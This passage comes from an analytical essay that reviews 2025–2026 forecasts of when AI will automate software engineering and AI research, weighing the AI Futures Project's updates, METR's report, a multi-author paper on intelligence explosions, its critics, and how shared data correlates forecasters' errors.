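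An Automated Coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets a higher standard, which is that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), most of the 2025 shift to later dates came from a better model of how AI speeds up research, not from disappointing results. The 2026 changes came more from new data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in METR's time horizons and the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6.

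The team also checks the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this figure to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

In August, the AI Futures Project added a simple method based on coding uplift. It assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

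log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, gives November 2027. Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the group chose values for uncertain inputs in all three methods, and acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed its views.

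The largest recent change in forecasts came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

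The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the report implied AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

Such a surprising result should have made Lifland and colleagues doubt the measurement as well as change their forecast. METR's estimate of the total speed-up was uncertain, and its figure for AI's share was a guess. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives a median date of February 2027 for the milestone, but Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations put it later, between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

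In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing their internal progress. That seems too harsh, because an outside check on a company's claims is real evidence.

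### A joint paper and its critics

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto. The others include Clark of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, along with economists, philosophers and policy researchers.

Together they say that, at the present rate, AI will take over most, and perhaps all, of the work of AI research and development in the next few years. They say an intelligence explosion might soon follow and that governments should prepare urgently. They also judge that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to start one, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

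The paper gives no probability or date for an intelligence explosion. It describes the evidence on compute as mixed and says there are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. It also says AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, and that even superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much.

This caution makes the statement more believable but less informative. A text with 22 authors usually contains what all of them can accept, and "might soon" could mean a 10 percent chance or a 70 percent chance. The signatures show that prominent scientists, including people at competing companies, take the possibility seriously, but not how likely they think it is. The signatories also weren't chosen as a representative sample of the field.

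*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, found that specialists disagreed about how likely extreme scenarios were. It notes that some observers regard AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. That view has since become harder to defend, because AI now completes some research work with little supervision.

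Critics in late 2026 made narrower objections. Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* on September 27 that an explosion is not imminent. On November 17, Salvaggio (2026) called recursive self-improvement a speculative concept in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He pointed out that Anthropic had redacted METR's most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to distrust the precise numbers, but they aren't evidence that progress hasn't sped up. Smith wrote on November 20 that he increasingly doubted whether the intelligence explosion was the right subject for the AI safety debate.

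Some of these views are compatible with the joint paper, since someone can think an explosion is unlikely before 2029 and still want governments to prepare for one. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed up progress, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so someone can accept the direction and doubt the speed.

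The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he stands by that view but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

### How much the forecasts add

People inside AI companies have the best information, but their salaries, shares and reputations depend on AI's success. The AI Futures Project's forecasts offer one small test of whether insiders' views deserve extra weight. In April 2026, the project noted that some company researchers expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and it gave their claims little weight. By November, its own forecasts had moved much closer to theirs. This suggests that the insiders knew something outsiders didn't, but automated research has not arrived, and much of the evidence behind the change came from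 an AI company.

The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Field and colleagues interviewed a company researcher who planned work around METR's time horizons. Clark and the AI Futures Project used the same data, and the AI Futures Project later also relied on Anthropic's staff surveys and METR's report. Field and colleagues also asked participants about *AI 2027* and described the scenario to those who did not know it.

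If the data that forecasters share are misleading, many of them will be wrong in the same direction. Suppose a forecast date is typically off by two years because of the shared data and by one year because of the forecaster's own judgment. A single forecast is then off by about 2.2 years (√(2² + 1²)). Averaging ten forecasts reduces this only to about 2.0 years, because the shared error remains. If the ten forecasters had used entirely separate evidence, the average would have been off by about 0.7 years.
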